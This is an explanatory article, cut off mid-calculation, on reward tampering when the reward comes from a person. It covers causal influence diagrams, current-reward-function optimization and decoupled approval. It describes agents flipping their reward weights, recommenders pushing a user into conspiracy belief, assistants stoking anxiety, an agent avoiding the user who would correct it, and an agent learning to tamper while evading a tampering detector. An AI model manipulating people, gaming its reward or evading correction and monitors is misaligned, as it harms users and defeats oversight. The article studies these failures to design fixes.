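# Why Fixes for Reward Tampering Fail When the Thing Tampered With Is a Person

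## What is reward tampering, and what is different when a person is tampered with?

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system, trained to collect reward, increases its reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the task. In the formal literature, that process is usually a computer program. In many systems, though, a person supplies the reward by clicking on a video or rating an answer. The system can then tamper with the person by changing their desires, beliefs or mood.

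Reward tampering arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns from scores. At each time step the agent is in some state, a description of its surroundings, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The state and action together determine how likely each possible next state is. A reward function scores states or actions, and a standard agent maximizes the expected sum of those scores over an episode. A robot vacuum cleaner's state might be only the positions of dirt and furniture, but the state of an agent that acts in the wider world may have to cover everything, including the people who do the scoring.

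### Received reward and intended reward

This standard model assumes that designers can choose the scores so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption and distinguish the implemented reward, which is the score the agent receives, from the intended reward, which is the score its designers meant it to receive. Designers usually hope that the two will match under certain conditions, such as the agent leaving the scoring program alone and not interfering with the feedback that trains it. Tampering means causing such a condition to fail.

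The definition is narrower than "reward hacking", which covers any way of getting unintended reward. Everitt and colleagues exclude cases where an agent exploits a badly written score but leaves the scoring process intact. They also distinguish between changing the reward function itself and corrupting the information it receives about the world.

Some examples of reward tampering are real. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. In 1954 Olds and Milner implanted electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that delivered the current until they forgot to eat and sleep. The computer scientist Stuart Russell conjectures that social media algorithms alter users' emotional state to collect more "likes".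 If he is right, and if the algorithms' task was to serve useful content, reward tampering with people is already happening.

The running example of Everitt and colleagues is a gridworld, a toy environment made of square cells. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and the designers want diamonds in a goal area and rocks kept out of it. In the plain version the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. The version with tampering adds a tile for the user and two tiles that hold the agent's own reward parameters, a weight for diamonds and a weight for rocks. The received reward at each step is then:

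(diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area)

The episode starts with weights that mistakenly reward rocks instead of diamonds. Visiting the user sets both weights to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. When the agent stands on a parameter tile, the corresponding weight flips between −1 and +1. The designers rely on the agent not to bypass the user or step on the parameter tiles.

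An agent that maximizes received reward does step on them. Its best plan is to set both weights to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that visited the user and brought in only the diamond would receive 1 per step, the same as the intended reward.

Nothing in the mathematics of the gridworld singles out the parameter tiles. Someone has to declare that these two cells count as a reward function and that avoiding the user counts as a violation. Without that declaration, the agent is just playing a game well, and stepping on tiles is part of the game. The declaration is easy to make for a program, but for a person, someone would have to specify which parts of the mind make up the reward function and which ways of changing them are violations, and people disagree about both.

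### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent benefits from tampering, without solving each environment from scratch. In these graphs, square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it maximizes (its utility), and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means one variable may causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

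*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment. Suppose an agent could choose how its decision affects a variable X, independently of everything else the decision does. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if that choice would change its expected utility under every optimal policy. In a diagram with a single decision, such an incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node.

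*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both halves of the test with a lecturer who cares about students' test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, and the lecturer would like to eliminate it, but it fails the test because the decision does not affect it. Reviews of the lecturer's latest research paper fail both halves, since the decision does not affect them and they do not affect the results.

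*Agent Incentives* applies the same test to a recommender system that chooses posts to maximize clicks. Posts shape the user's opinions and opinions shape clicks, so the opinions are on a path from the system's decision to its utility. For example, the system may gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. One redesign replaces actual clicks with the clicks a separately trained model predicts for the user as they were originally. This removes the path through the user's opinions, provided the model predicts the original user's clicks and has not learned the effects of earlier posts.

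In the gridworld with editable weights, the agent's first action can affect the reward by changing the next state of the board or by changing the weights. The designers want the agent to use the first path. Tampering uses the second.

Newer work still relies on the method. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses these diagrams to formalize the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent on immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of each step, and uses the path test to compare this agent's incentives with those of an ordinary agent. The ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward in the episode, while the agent trained with MONA has one only on the next state and the reward and approval attached to it.

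A diagram can rule an incentive out, because without a path no choice of numbers can create one. A path shows only that some choice of numbers would create the incentive. The actual numbers may not, and even if they do, acting on the incentive may lower the agent's total reward. The diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and its conclusions are reliable only if its causal assumptions are. The definition leaves out side effects, which matter a great deal when a person is involved. Every optimal policy might push a person's opinions in the same direction even though no path leads from those opinions to the reward, and the test would not detect this influence.

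### Bob and the conspiracy content

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives probably the smallest useful example of tampering with a person. A user called Bob can be in one of two cognitive states. A cognitive state is everything in a person that affects how they evaluate an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Bob starts in his natural state. At each step, the AI system either shows him conspiracy content, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or does nothing, which leaves him in the natural state or returns him to it.

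Bob wants opposite things from the system in his natural and influenced states. Natural Bob gives a score of +10 to doing nothing and −100 to showing him the content, while influenced Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and +100 to showing him the content. (The full set of payoffs appears in a companion example about an AI personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.) Each set of scores applies whichever state Bob is in, so natural Bob does not want to be shown the content even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob wants to be shown it even if he later stops being one.

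Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's scores, with each score based on the view he holds when he gives it. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this when they add up clicks, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. Over H steps, doing nothing scores 10H. Showing the content every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps, for a total of 100H − 200. This is more than 10H whenever H is at least 3.

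| Steps | Do nothing throughout | Show the content throughout | Show the content throughout, scored only by Bob's natural view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

Mixed plans do not help. Each step of delay earns 10 instead of the 100 an influenced Bob would give, and stopping partway brings a penalty of 100 from an influenced Bob who misses his content. So for any horizon above two steps, the best policy is to influence Bob at once and keep going. The last column shows that this plan gets worse with every step when judged by Bob's original preferences. It still earns the highest total because the rewards come from Bob after the system has changed his preferences.

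Bob's case also shows the limits of the path test. A path runs from the first action through Bob's cognitive state to the second reward whether there are two steps or three. The test therefore flags both cases, and only the payoffs show that a two-step system does not tamper with him.

Even if Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist and scored it far below −100, the system would still influence him, but only at longer horizons. At −1,000, it leaves him alone for horizons of up to twelve steps and influences him from thirteen. Natural Bob could raise his penalty in line with the horizon, but Carroll and colleagues point out that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and so on without end. They defend the original numbers as answers a person might plausibly give if asked, in each state, to rate the system's actions.

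A defender of the sum could still say that converting Bob is right if the scores are correct. They would also have to assume that well-being can be added up across time and that a point from natural Bob is worth the same as a point from influenced Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

A short horizon would protect Bob, but it would not prevent every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues consider a class of deterministic settings with two cognitive states, where a person who enters the second cannot return to the first. They prove that if the average reward available after the change is higher than any available without it, a long enough horizon always makes influence optimal. But they also describe clickbait, which earns reward immediately and disillusions the user afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead serves it. A longer horizon leads the system to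 avoid clickbait, but may introduce kinds of influence that take longer to produce reward, such as encouraging addiction.

### How a person differs from a reward program

The arithmetic in Bob's case is much the same as in the gridworld, with his cognitive state in place of the parameter tile and conspiracy content in place of the step that flips it. But a person differs from a reward program in at least four ways, each of which casts doubt on assumptions that look harmless for a program.

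People change even when nobody has tampered with them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who for health reasons asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She may simply have changed her mind. Whole populations change too, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt shifts in conditions among the causes. A change in Alice doesn't prove that something went wrong, whereas in the gridworld a weight that changes without a visit to the user does. To detect tampering with Alice, we would need to know how she would have changed without the assistant, which nobody can observe.

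People also act on their preferences when they choose what to buy, how to vote and whom to spend time with. The weights in the gridworld, by contrast, affect only the score. Everitt and colleagues call such a reward function private, meaning that it does not directly affect later states of the world. Changing someone's preferences is therefore a way of changing the world, and an agent could have a use for it even if its own reward never depended directly on those preferences.

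A person also has no source code that anyone can read. An engineer can print out a program's reward parameters and compare them with a stored copy, but has to infer a person's evaluations from clicks, ratings and choices, which reflect much besides preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that standard methods may conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that people prefer clickbait because they click on it. They therefore treat a person's "reward function" as whatever the best available learning method would output for that person in their current cognitive state. Under that definition, a false belief can register as a change in reward. It is then hard to separate altering a reward function from corrupting its inputs, since deceiving someone and changing their tastes may look identical in the data.

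Finally, people have a say in how they are changed. Flipping a weight in the gridworld only defeats the designers' purpose, but changing a person can also wrong that person. People can object to being changed or ask for it. Students and therapy patients do ask, and beneficial influence may be the main purpose of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. Preferences about which preferences to have and how to form them are called meta-preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that they should constrain what an AI system may optimize, because people partly form their preferences through their dealings with such systems. The model with Bob can represent meta-preferences only indirectly, by making influence optimal or not under one of his views, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. A fix that blocked every change in a person would therefore be too strong, although blocking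 every change except the user's own updates is close to ideal for a program.

### The four fixes

Four families of fixes for reward tampering recur in the formal literature. Current-reward-function optimization has the agent score predicted futures with its current reward function, even if that function would later change. Decoupled approval trains the agent on feedback about an action sampled independently of the one it takes. A path-specific objective ignores any effect of an action that passes through a protected variable, such as a user's opinions. An impact measure penalizes the agent for changing the world, or the options available in it, relative to a baseline such as doing nothing.

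## Does judging plans by today's reward function protect a person's preferences?

Current-reward-function optimization leaves an agent free to change its reward function but removes the benefit of doing so. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2007 while designing Gödel machines, hypothetical agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that scores them. Such an agent could write itself a rule that gives it higher scores. To prevent this, Schmidhuber had the agent simulate possible futures and score them all with its current rule.

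Everitt and colleagues state the change in one line. Let S_t be the state at time t, and let Θ_t be the reward parameters in force at that time, such as the two weights in the gridworld. R(S_t; Θ_t) is then the reward those parameters give to that state. A standard agent choosing an action at time k maximizes the expected value of

the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over all later times t.

With the fix, it maximizes the expected value of

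the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over the same times.

Only the subscript on Θ differs. The sum now uses Θ_k, which the agent cannot alter because its value is set before the agent acts. The agent can still alter later parameters, but they no longer appear in the sum.

In the gridworld, the initial weights are +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The standard agent plans to set both weights to +1 and bring in a rock and a diamond. Under the initial weights, that outcome is worth 1 − 1 = 0, while a rock alone is worth 1, so an agent that judges plans by those weights has no reason to spend steps flipping the diamond weight.

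### Anticipating a new objective or ignoring it

With this fix, the agent may undo its earlier work if the parameters change, because it then has a new objective. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency. Everitt and colleagues describe two kinds of agent that handle it differently.

An anticipating ("TI-considering") agent takes future changes to its objective into account. It plans backwards from the last step, working out what it would do under each reward function it might have by then, and chooses its earlier actions accordingly. In the gridworld, it predicts that visiting the user would make it collect diamonds later, which is a loss under its present weights. So it avoids the user, stays off the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in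 2008 that agents would tend to protect their goals in this way.

An indifferent agent ("TI-ignoring") plans as if its present weights will guide all its later actions. It takes the first step, then plans again with whatever weights it has by then. Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on agents that people can safely interrupt. In the gridworld, the user stands on the direct route out of the agent's starting corner, and the agent has no reason to go around. It walks onto the user's tile, the user corrects the weights, and the agent gathers diamonds as intended.

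This good result depends partly on the layout of the board. An indifferent agent has no motive to avoid correction or to seek it, so it would not travel to a user in a far corner, and it would step on a parameter tile that lay on its direct route.

Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers may make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA, which updates on the action the agent actually takes next, produce anticipating agents. Q-learning, which updates as if the agent will always take the best action next, may produce indifferent ones.

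### Three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues claim that an anticipating agent has no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it, and that an indifferent agent has no reason to influence it at all. These claims depend on up to three assumptions, each of which amounts to a missing arrow in the causal influence diagram.

| Assumption | What it means | Needed for the anticipating agent? | Needed for the indifferent agent? |
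|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function does not directly affect the state of the world | Yes | Yes |
| Uninformative | The reward function reveals nothing about how the world responds to actions | Yes | No |
| State-based | The reward at a given time depends on the state, and not on which reward function is then in force | Yes | Yes |

The indifferent agent does not need the second assumption because it plans as if it will never look at later reward functions. Any information they contain is therefore useless to its plan.

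An agent preserves the reward function, in this sense, if every policy that is optimal under the later function is also optimal under the earlier one, even if the two functions differ. The agent is protecting what its later self will do, and the exact parameters matter only because they affect that behavior.

The assumptions can fail even for software. If others can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may gain by editing it to look cooperative. An anticipating agent may also gain by modifying its reward function if the user's reaction would reveal something useful. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy the assumptions, and recommend judging case by case how much that matters. All three assumptions are doubtful when the reward function belongs to a person.

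### People act on what they want

Carroll and colleagues describe a user called Charlie who wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His AI assistant can leave him alone, or it can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three or four units. Suppose the assistant scores every day by Charlie's original wish to drink two, and nothing can change this scoring rule.

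| | Leave Charlie alone | Persuade him to aim for three |
|---|---|---|
| Units he drinks per day | 1 | 2 |
| Daily score by his original view | −1 | 0 |
| Daily score by the view he then holds | −1 | −5 |

The assistant does best by persuading Charlie to aim for three. He then drinks the two units he originally wanted, but he still misses his target and now worries about it too. The persuasion takes effect on the second day, so the assistant's total over ten days is −1, compared with −10 if it had left him alone. If we instead score each day by the view Charlie holds that day, persuading him gives a total of −46, while leaving him alone still gives −10.

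The assistant's reward function stays fixed, but the assistant can still score higher by changing Charlie's. Its words affect his target, his target affects the water he drinks, and the water he drinks affects the score. Making the assistant indifferent would not prevent this, because indifference only removes the causal path through the assistant's own later choices, and this path runs through Charlie's. This is why both designs need the reward function to be private.

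Carroll and colleagues concede that the example is a little implausible, and few people miss their targets by exactly one unit. But the incentive requires only that what people want affects what they do, and that the system earns reward for what they do. A fitness assistant that earns reward for completed workouts meets both conditions. If making a user ashamed of their body leads to more workouts, the assistant can earn more reward by doing so, even while scoring each workout exactly as the user did on the first day.

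A fixed objective can also give a system a reason to stop someone from changing. Carroll and colleagues give a thought experiment based on *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. A person and a robot earn 25 points for each finished soup, and the person gets a small bonus for doing the job they currently prefer. Doing a job makes them like it more. At first, the person cares only about delivering soups. Putting a single onion in a pot would move their taste halfway towards onion work, and the pair might then divide the work differently. A robot that scores the game by the person's initial taste would count that shift as a loss, so it has an incentive to block the person from reaching the onions, even when adding one would help the team.

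One way to avoid this problem with a frozen objective is to score only what the system itself produces. The recommender in *Agent Incentives* that earns reward for predicted clicks works this way, so nothing the user later does can raise its score. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the prediction model to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone, to keep the effects of earlier posts out of the predictions.

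This could suit a news feed, where it makes some sense to judge each post by itself. It suits a tutor or fitness coach much less, because the point of their work is what the person does afterwards. Scoring a coach only on its messages would stop it from earning reward by changing the user's tastes, but it would also remove the direct reward for helping the user exercise.

### Preferences carry information, and some are about other preferences

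A person's preferences often provide evidence about the world, unlike the weights in the gridworld, which provide none about how rocks move. A diner who goes off a restaurant may have got food poisoning there, and a patient's growing dislike of a pill may be the first sign of a side effect. The assumption that preferences provide no such evidence looks especially weak because a cognitive state includes beliefs, many of which are about the world. An anticipating assistant might therefore gain by provoking a user and learning from the reaction, a particular motive that an indifferent assistant would not have.

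The state-based assumption fails because people care about what they come to want. A smoker, for example, may want to stop wanting cigarettes. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research that distinguishes such meta-preferences, along with other longer-term commitments, from momentary wants and practical goals. A score based only on whether the smoker smokes misses part of this wish, since someone who resists a craving every day still wants cigarettes.

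Designers could include the smoker's wish in the reward function. The smoker's later preferences would then affect the score directly, and the assistant would have a reason to change them, as the smoker requested. If designers left the wish out, the assumption would stay true, but the assistant would ignore part of what the smoker wants. I think this is a reason to doubt that the assumption is even desirable for people, because it rules out a reasonable request as well as the perverse incentive it rules out for a program.

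### Why preserving a mind is different from preserving code

An anticipating agent that preserves its own reward function can do damage by doing the wrong job. In the gridworld, it gathers rocks and avoids the user who would have corrected it. But keeping a reward weight at +1 does not harm the weight, and it takes little effort because the weight stays there until something overwrites it.

*Constructive Alignment* collects evidence that a person's preferences change at several speeds. Adolescents are especially sensitive to novelty and their peers' approval, while older adults put more weight on emotionally meaningful relationships. Within a single day, hunger and arousal alter how people judge risks and delays. People who plan to wait for a larger reward often switch to a smaller, earlier one as it gets close, even though they have learned nothing new about either. Choosing something can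 itself make people value it more, most often when they had no strong preference before.

To preserve a person's current preferences, a system would have to work against ordinary causes of change. It could hide information, discourage new friendships or steer the person away from unfamiliar experiences, as the robot keeps the cook away from the onions. All of these interfere with someone's life to stop them from changing their mind. There is also no agreed correct set of preferences to preserve. The designers of the gridworld know that diamonds should count for +1, but nobody has a similar specification for a person.

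People sometimes ask others to hold them to a decision. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people enforce rules on themselves, and Carroll and colleagues note that many turn to someone else for help with this. Alice does so when she asks her assistant to refuse her future orders of unhealthy food. Preserving a person's preferences is easier to defend when the person has asked for it and knows how to end it, but an anticipating agent has an incentive to preserve them even when neither is true.

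### Bob and reward lock-in

Applying the fix to a person requires deciding whether "today's" reward function should be updated when their preferences change. Everitt and colleagues' formula settles this for a program by having the agent use Θ_k at each time k, so the agent picks up any change as soon as it happens. A system could do the same with a person by re-reading their preferences at every step, or it could read them once at the start and use that reading for the whole interaction.

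Carroll and colleagues call this second objective "initial reward", and in their main comparison of alignment objectives they match Everitt and colleagues' approach to it. They also think it describes one interpretation of reward modelling, a common method in which developers learn a reward function from human feedback and then train a system to maximize it. This interpretation assumes that the feedback captures one person's views at the start and that training then covers long interactions with that person.

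Judging plans by Bob's initial reward function works well if he starts in his natural state. Natural Bob prefers that the system do nothing, so the system never shows him conspiracy content, however long the horizon. This is an improvement on adding up his scores as he gives them.

Now suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first reads his preferences. Influenced Bob wants to see the content at every step, so the system keeps showing it, which keeps him influenced. Suppose he also has a small chance of returning to his natural state on his own. Natural Bob would object to the content, but if he returns, the system still scores its actions by the preferences it read first. It shows him the content again, and by the next step he is back in the influenced state.

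Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, where a system unnaturally keeps a person in one cognitive state over the course of an interaction. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could keep a whole society's values from changing for a very long time. Reward lock-in concerns one person and one system, but they note that it could overlap with value lock-in if many people used such a system for long enough.

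Whether the fix protects Bob therefore depends on when the system reads his preferences. The case for reading them before anything has influenced him looks weaker in the example of the AI personal trainer, which has the same payoffs. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and in this state she doesn't want the trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once energized, she wants nudges, even for times when she will be tired. If the trainer reads her preferences while she is tired, it never nudges her. Many people who want the system to act on Bob's initial preferences will be less sure that it should act on Diana's.

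Carroll and colleagues also consider a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on the user's initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if the user would have come to question them without it. Retraining it from time to time may not help, because a user already set in those patterns may ask the chatbot to keep encouraging them.

The first reading of a person's preferences may be unreliable even when nobody has influenced the person beforehand. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments in which people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate rather than the equivalent death rate, and others in which preferences depend on whether people choose, rate or price the options. If a system keeps using its first reading, it may preserve the effects of a badly worded question along with the person's wishes.

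### The writer's curse

In the examples so far, freezing has protected a person's first preferences or held the person to them, except in Charlie's case, where the assistant gained by changing his target. In the "writer's curse", which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a system destroys a person's first preferences while serving them.

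Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will come to dislike the life and score each step of it at −10. An assistant that judges plans only by Derek's initial reward function encourages him to become a poet and then keeps encouraging him indefinitely. Its plan would be the same even if the later scores were −1,000, because those scores never enter its objective.

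The assistant gets Charlie to drink more by changing his target, whereas Derek's dislike of poetry is a by-product, since the assistant would earn just as much reward if he enjoyed being a poet. Carroll and colleagues say that using the initial reward removes "direct" incentives to influence people. By the path test, that claim seems right for Derek, if his dislike plays no part in keeping him writing poetry. It is wrong for Charlie, because his preferences are not private. Carroll and colleagues' own definition of an influence incentive covers both cases, because it requires only that every optimal policy change the person compared with doing nothing.

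Carroll and colleagues class the assistant's behaviour as undesirable, but whether Derek is worse off is debatable, because he said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. Someone who thinks ambitions can matter more than contentment could defend the assistant's first push. Continuing to push after Derek has tried the life and wants to leave it seems much harder to defend.

### Reading the person again at every step

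An assistant that re-reads Derek's preferences would stop pushing at that point. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues describe this version as "essentially identical" to Everitt and colleagues' indifferent agent, although in their main comparison they match the approach to freezing. The distinction changes what happens in several of their examples.

| Example | First reading frozen | Preferences re-read at every step |
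|---|---|---|
| Bob, starting natural | Never shows the content | Never shows the content |
| Bob, starting influenced | Always shows it, even if he returns to his natural state by himself | Shows it unless he returns to his natural state by himself |
| Derek | Keeps pushing him to be a poet | Pushes him until he dislikes it, then stops |
| A user who clicks on clickbait | Keeps serving clickbait | Serves clickbait until the user is disillusioned, then serves news |

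Re-reading looks better in every row where the two differ, because the system at least responds to the person's current preferences, though only after they have changed. Each plan still counts only the preferences the person has when the system makes the plan, so the system still turns Derek into an unhappy poet and still disillusions the user, even if it can predict both outcomes. If giving up poetry revived Derek's ambition, the assistant would push him back into poetry, much as the agent in the gridworld might push rocks in and then out again.

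Re-reading Charlie's target may be worse for him than freezing the first reading. Once he aims for three units he drinks two, so by his new standard he is again drinking too little. Carroll and colleagues list persuading him to aim for four as the best policy by that standard. An assistant that re-read his target would make him anxious a second time, while one with a frozen reading would stop at three.

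Re-reading also makes the choice between anticipating and ignoring matter more, because the person's later preferences now determine the system's later behavior. If the system anticipates this, it has a reason to keep the person from changing their mind, which is the same reason the anticipating agent in the gridworld avoids the user. If it ignores this, it loses that motive but keeps any incentive that comes from the effects of the person's own actions.

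Freezing disregards every later change of mind, while re-reading treats each one as a new instruction. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on aligning AI with unstable moral preferences, argues that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. If people's later decisions reflect better-formed preferences, an AI system should probably follow them. If someone's decisions change because they have stopped considering all the information in front of them, there is a case for ignoring the change. Current-reward-function optimization cannot distinguish these cases, because neither the first reading nor the latest one records what caused the change.

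## Does asking for approval of actions not taken protect the person who approves?

Decoupled approval leaves feedback open to tampering but is designed to make the tampering useless. The agent takes one action and asks for a score on another, which it picks separately. If the action it takes distorts the scores, the distortion affects the score of whichever action it asked about, so tampering earns no special credit. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) bases the method on a 2014 proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for agents that follow a supervisor's approval.

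In the motivating example from Uesato and colleagues, a personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and training rewards it for high ratings. The assistant may then learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for instance by making them more inclined to rate it highly. The researchers wanted an assistant that follows the user's current preferences and has no incentive to influence those preferences.

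### Feedback that can arrive corrupted

The formal setting is a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, which adds queries, feedback and corruption to the standard model of states and actions. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends the user a query k. The user's true answer is δ(s, k). The action moves the world to a new state s′, and the agent then receives the feedback c(s′, k, δ(s, k)). The corruption function c can alter the answer in a way that depends on the new state, and therefore on the action the agent just took.

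In decoupled approval, each query is about an action, and the user answers with a score for how much they approve of taking it. The user is supposed to consider all the consequences, including distant ones, so the agent does not need to plan ahead. At each step, it can choose the action with the highest expected approval and give no weight to later scores, which is called myopic optimization.

No algorithm can learn under every possible corruption. If tampering replaced every answer with the same number, the answers would contain no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback on every query:

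c(s, k, d) = d + c_s

Here d is the true answer and c_s is a fixed offset for each state. They call this additive query-independent corruption. An example is a button that adds 50 points to whatever score comes next. The offset can depend on whether the agent pressed the button, but not on which action the agent asked about.

Suppose the supervisor rates pressing the button at −10 and a useful action at 5. In ordinary approval training, the agent always asks about the action it has just taken. It reads a rating of −10 + 50 = 40 after pressing the button and 5 after the useful action, so it learns to press the button.

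### Why the corruption cancels

The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval repeats five steps:

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy and, independently, a query k from the same policy.
3. It carries out a, and the world moves to s′.
4. It receives the score δ(s, k) + c_s′, which is the user's approval of k plus the corruption.
5. It changes its policy to make k more likely or less likely, in proportion to that score.

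Setting k equal to a in the second step would turn this back into ordinary approval training.

The proof that tampering gains nothing takes a few lines. Let π(k | s) be the probability of choosing k in state s, and let ∇ log π(k | s) be the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make k more likely. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c_s′) ∇ log π(k | s)].

The offset c_s′ depends on the action taken, and the agent drew that action independently of k. The average therefore splits into

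E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last factor is zero. Averaging ∇ log π(k | s) over all queries gives the gradient of the sum of their probabilities, and that sum is always 1. This leaves only the first term, which is the update the agent would have received without corruption.

In the button example, suppose the agent presses the button half the time. The corruption then adds 25 to the average feedback for each action. Pressing the button averages 15 and the useful action averages 30, so the useful action keeps its original lead of 15 points.

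The result applies to average updates, so individual updates can still be noisy. Uesato and colleagues also do not prove that a neural network trained this way will reach the best policy. But the supervisor does not have to recognise or penalise tampering, which matters because nobody can list every form of it in advance.

In the Q-learning version, which estimates a value for each action, Uesato and colleagues found that drawing the action taken and the action asked about separately was not enough to keep them independent. The policy changes during training, and when it favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Queries about tampering then tend to receive inflated scores, even though asking has no effect on the corruption. The researchers corrected this by giving larger updates to rarely asked queries. In a two-state example, the agent favoured the desired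 action at least four-fifths of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, 15 without it, and none without decoupling.

### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores each feedback score as the distance between two blocks. The agent reads its feedback from the blocks, but it can also push or throw them. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading as well.

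In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects apples in a large room for 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Taking that apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

A neural network that had learned the task from true rewards supplied the approval in place of a person, and it was not designed to penalise tampering. For comparison, the researchers trained an ideal agent that received true rewards directly, without the blocks.

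| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ideal agent with true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

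The ideal agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental contact. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate. Most of the fall from 78% came from replacing long-term rewards with approval and optimizing one step at a time, even without decoupling. Agents with approval but no decoupling gathered apples as intended and tampered when their route took them close to the blocks. They had no reason to seek out the blocks, because an agent that optimizes one step at a time gains nothing from setting up a later opportunity.

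The benefit of decoupling therefore depends on how often the agent's ordinary behaviour brings it near its feedback. In a second task, where the approving network did penalise tampering, every approval agent tampered in at most 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. By contrast, an assistant that talks to the person who rates it is always near its feedback, because every message it sends reaches that person.

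The detector was a neural network that learned to recognise tampering from labelled examples. It caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. The researchers then trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the detector was more than 50% confident. The new agent eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

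These results are from 2020 and are averaged over two training runs per agent, and the agents needed around 100 million steps of experience. They are still useful evidence that the method can work when the query-independence assumption is only roughly true, because the blocks in REALab do not satisfy it exactly. But the tampering corrupted only the message from the approving network and never changed the network's judgement.

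### Persuasion raises approval of the thing it promotes

Some effects on people resemble the button. If an assistant puts its user in a good mood, and the user then adds two points to every rating, decoupled approval removes the incentive to do so, because the algorithm uses only the user's ranking of the assistant's possible actions, and that ranking has not changed.

Persuasion is different because its purpose is to change the ranking. A message that convinces someone to value conspiracy content raises their approval of being shown it and may lower their approval of everything else. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it can raise the observed feedback specifically on queries about that action. They acknowledge that such actions violate their assumption, which they say is too strong for many real settings.

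To illustrate, the calculation below applies the decoupled algorithm to Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob. Suppose the system shows Bob the content with probability p and, whether or not he saw it, he answers a separately drawn query immediately afterwards. When he answers, he is influenced with probability p and natural with probability 1 − p.

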